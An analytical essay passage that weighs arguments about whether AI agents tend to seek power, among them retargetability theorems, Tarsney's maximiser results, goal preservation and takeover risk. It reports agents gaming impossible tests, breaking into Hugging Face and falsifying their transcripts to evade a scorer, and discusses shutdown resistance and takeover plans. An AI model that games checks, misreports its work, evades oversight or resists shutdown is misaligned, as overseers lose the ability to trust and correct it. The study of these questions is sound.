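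Real systems rarely follow optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition, called retargetability. It concerns a decision rule with adjustable settings, such as the utilities of the outcomes. Suppose that for every setting that makes the rule favour a small set of outcomes, there are n swaps that make it favour a larger set instead, and that these swaps never produce the same new setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

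number that favour the larger set ≥ n × number that favour the smaller set

The proof is a counting argument, in which every setting that favours the smaller set corresponds to n others that favour the larger one. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, the result covers every rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. These rules include taking the best of a few options drawn at random, satisficing by choosing at random among all options above a threshold, and even minimising utility. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 always survives in the two arrangements where dying is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. A rule that always takes the same action isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

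Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward more readily changes what the system does. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An early learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, whatever items the designer rewards. An algorithm that can reach a sword in another room will go there if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, so swapping the two values changes where it goes. People want general AI systems because they can redirect them to new tasks.

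### One outcome or three

A small example shows which non-maximisers behave like maximisers. An agent chooses between two paths. One leads to a single outcome, and the other lets it choose among three more. The utility of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A maximiser takes the second path whenever it leads to the best of the four outcomes, which is 75% of the time.

A satisficer might choose at random among outcomes that score at least 0.5, or among all four if none does. It also takes the second path 75% of the time, because it treats all outcomes alike and three of the four are on that path.

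The result changes if the satisficer stays on the first path by default and leaves only when the outcome there scores below 0.5 and at least one of the three outcomes on the second path reaches 0.5. It then leaves with probability ½ × (1 − (½)³) = 7/16, or about 44%. With a threshold of t and n outcomes on the second path, the probability is t × (1 − tⁿ).

| Decision rule | Takes the second path if it has 3 outcomes | If it has 30 |
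|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 75% | 97% |
| Choose at random among outcomes of at least 0.5 | 75% | 97% |
| Stay unless the first outcome is below 0.1 and another reaches 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Stay unless the first outcome is below 0.5 and another reaches 0.5 | 44% | 50% |
| Stay unless the first outcome is below 0.9 and another reaches 0.9 | 24% | 86% |

The theorem doesn't cover the agents that stay by default, because they treat the first path as special. If all four outcomes meet the threshold, swapping their utilities never makes such an agent leave. An agent with a default and modest standards therefore rarely takes the path with more options, however many there are. With high standards and many alternatives, it behaves much more like a maximiser.

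In the example, taking the second path carries no disadvantage or risk. The three outcomes also need not involve power over people, since they could be three rooms. Finally, the example uses utilities drawn at random, whereas developers train their systems towards particular behaviour.

### What the counts depend on

Thorstad objects that the 2021 theorems concern the wrong kind of power. In the theorems, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Even an agent that wants to save the whales would want this kind of power. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

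The counts also depend on how we divide the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example above, splitting the first path's single outcome into nine versions with independent utilities would make a maximiser choose that path 75% of the time instead of 25%.

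The split changes nothing if the agent values all nine versions equally, as a sensible agent arguably would. But claiming that it does requires an assumption about the agent's values, and the counting argument was supposed to work without one. The money-pump argument has the same problem.

Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the utilities it has, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Training also doesn't assign utilities at random. If training reliably gave the first outcome in the example a utility between 0.9 and 1, a maximiser would take the second path only about 14% of the time.

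Turner, who proved the theorems, accepts the general point. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he writes that anyone who predicts bad outcomes from AI has to take a view on how AI systems will tend to select plans. He doesn't conclude that powerful systems would be safe, since they might still tend to select dangerous plans.

### When power is worth its price

Christian Tarsney derives a more general result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, but assumes almost nothing about its goals. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about every lottery that the other does, and some more. He proves that a maximiser with a random utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, and may give something up or take some risk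 to get it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing, as a destroyed one would, or do something else.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close others. For such choices, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, which leaves ⅙ for each of the rest. The table gives the highest expected utility that each of two agents can get from each position.

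| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other wants to bring about the one good outcome.

The predictions are stronger for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, since no position could be much better for a maximiser. But trying to get it may not be worthwhile. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent should try only if its chance of success exceeds the value of its present prospects, which means above 90% if those prospects are worth 0.9 and above 20% if they are worth 0.2. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for absolute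 power.

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

An AI system could also have an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney replies that someone who knows nothing about its goals should consider an attraction to power just as likely, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. But developers do know something about a system's goals, because they train it against overreaching and test the results. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems resemble random draws, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

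His result depends on assuming a maximiser, and he calls that assumption substantive. Thornley's neutral agent would also have more options if it survived, but it does not give up anything to change when it shuts down.

### Keeping options and keeping goals

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also asks what instrumental rationality implies for agents with randomly selected desires. He finds a few convergent tendencies, one of which, according to Thorstad, is to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A tendency to preserve options is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible.

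A defender of convergence can reply that people who can switch an agent off could end nearly all its options at once. For many agents, preventing that would be worth losing some companionship. These agents then have a reason to control the switch, though not necessarily everything else.

Gallow also warns that power becomes trivially useful if we define it as the ability to achieve one's ends without sacrificing anything. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary, but he thinks they matter because they imply that agents will sometimes give something up to gain power. His results also cover other proposed means, such as gathering information, since an agent can always ignore new information and do what it would have done before.

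*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the common claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. Failing to take the means to a goal is irrational only while the agent has that goal, and an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it. Similarly, someone who gives up on climbing a mountain isn't irrational for leaving the ropes at home.

This shows that changing a goal need not be irrational, but a maximiser can foresee the change and have a reason to prevent it. If it ranks futures by how many paperclips they contain, it will rank a future in which it stops wanting paperclips below one in which it keeps wanting them, and it can act on that ranking before the change happens. An agent that cares only about doing its current task well, for as long as it has that task, has no such reason to resist the change.

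### Can the thesis predict anything?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is too unclearly defined to support real predictions, and that even on the best interpretation it describes AI behaviour poorly. Arepo groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true.

The complaint about definitions has a good answer. *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory page by the thesis's proponents, calls a strategy instrumental if an agent selects it because the agent expects it to achieve a later state, and calls strategies convergent if very different goals lead to similar strategies. Its example is a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. We could recognise the machine as the product of high technology without knowing its purpose, because many possible purposes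 would call for such cables. Tarsney gives exact conditions for three strengths of convergence.

A precise definition can still lead to poor predictions, and the evidence from the Hugging Face attack is mixed. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes a motive that earlier accounts left out. About 30% to 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents worked out how the test generated its answers, which was enough to earn full marks. But they assumed that a scorer would read their reasoning and penalise them for cheating, when no such scorer existed. About 1,200 of them broke into Hugging Face to learn how the supposed scorer worked and to falsify their own transcripts.

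The agents' efforts to gain access and hide what they had done fit instrumental convergence well. Survival is the standard example of a convergent means, but some agents ended their own runs to produce information for the others. This makes sense if the agents valued the group's success, but an observer who didn't know that would have wrongly predicted that they would try to keep running.

Social Europe interprets the attack as obedience, since the agents were serving goals that people had assigned them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasise that swarms of agents acquired resources and internet access, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. Much of the evidence fits both interpretations, because an agent that obeys an assigned goal can still seek resources to achieve it.

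The attack also resembles the enchanted broom more closely than earlier accounts suggested. The agents already had answers that would have passed, and they went to great lengths because they weren't sure of success. But they believed they would fail without the attack, so we still don't know whether they would have done as much to raise a 99% chance of success to 99.9%.

### Takeover attempts without a utility function

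Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback, bases his case for takeover risk on how models are trained rather than on theorems about rational choice. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

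This argument requires agents that search hard for new routes to a high score, but they don't need a single ranking of every outcome, since each agent could care only about the score on its own task. Christiano believes the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. An agent that cares about one score has a reason to seize the computers that run its test. It has less reason to keep them afterwards, unless it goes on trying to make its score more secure.

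In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that training can also give models a tendency to seek power even where it serves no further goal. Such models may be excellent at well-defined tasks like hacking but poor at judging whether a broader plan can work. Suppose a plan for taking over a country has ten steps, and the tenth is impossible. A maximiser with an accurate world model would have no reason to start, but a model with poor judgement might complete the first eight steps, including an attack on the electricity grid, before the plan failed.

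In this case, being a better maximiser would make the system safer, at least for a while. Taylor expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from systems that seek power rationally, because it can occur even if the system has no realistic chance of winning.

### Accidents and crowds

Systems that fail unpredictably can do serious harm without pursuing any stable goal, as the Hot Mess study predicts. The total harm then depends largely on how many actions the systems take. If an agent deletes the wrong database once in every 10 million actions, a billion actions a day would cause about 100 of these accidents daily. Copies of one model could also make the same mistake at the same time if they all received the same unusual input, and a copy assigned to check the others might miss the mistake too.

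Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the study's measurements but not the conclusion that organisations should focus on preventing accidents rather than constraining wrong goals. Measuring bias and variance requires a known correct answer, which much real work lacks. She worries most that a system could become detached from reality in a way that neither category captures.

Harm can also come from many systems that each behave reasonably. Suppose a building has 100 flats and a power supply of 200 kilowatts. Each flat has a simple controller that runs a 3-kilowatt heater whenever the temperature drops below 20 degrees. On a cold night all the heaters switch on at once and need 300 kilowatts, so the supply fails and every flat goes cold. None of the controllers tried to gain influence or had any information about the others. Improving each controller separately wouldn't necessarily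 help, because the problem lies in how they share the supply.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, Grace compares AI with corporations, which already combine the work of many limited agents. She observes that corporations can do things far beyond any individual and clearly pursue goals, though nobody assumes that they are coherent. Their goals differ from humanity's and they seek power, yet people have kept the resulting problems more or less under control.

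The comparison with corporations shows that an agent can seek power on a large scale without being a utility maximiser, but it is less reassuring about AI. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that the US and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company, and that we should expect the largest risks from the most powerful organisations. Corporations also depend on people who can resign, refuse an order or report a crime. A company staffed by copies of one AI model would lack that check, and it could add staff as fast as it could obtain computers.

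### If one developer builds a maximiser

Even if most AI systems are weak pseudo-agents, some developer might build one with a zealous drive to control the world. One commenter on Grace's essay raised this objection, while agreeing with her that advanced AI doesn't necessarily have such a drive. The risk of someone building such a system grows with the number of groups building advanced AI. If 50 developers each have an independent 2% chance of building one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

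The other systems would then have to contain it. The commenter saw a tension here. People who expect those systems to be safe often say that they won't plan ruthlessly over long periods, but people who expect them to provide a defence assume that they can foresee whatever a ruthless planner might do. Docile systems that follow human norms also might not do everything necessary to stop a rival that ignores those norms.

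An AI system that defends against attacks doesn't have to be a utility maximiser. It has to search for ways an attack could succeed, so a fixed set of reflexes isn't enough, but it could do that and still let people decide how to respond. Waiting for their approval would slow the response, however, and a fast attacker could exploit the delay.

The defenders would probably start out controlling most of the world's computers, since a newly built system would control few. This advantage helps them less the more routes of attack they have to guard. If there are 100 independent routes and the defenders can block each one 99% of the time, the chance that they block all 100 is about 37%.
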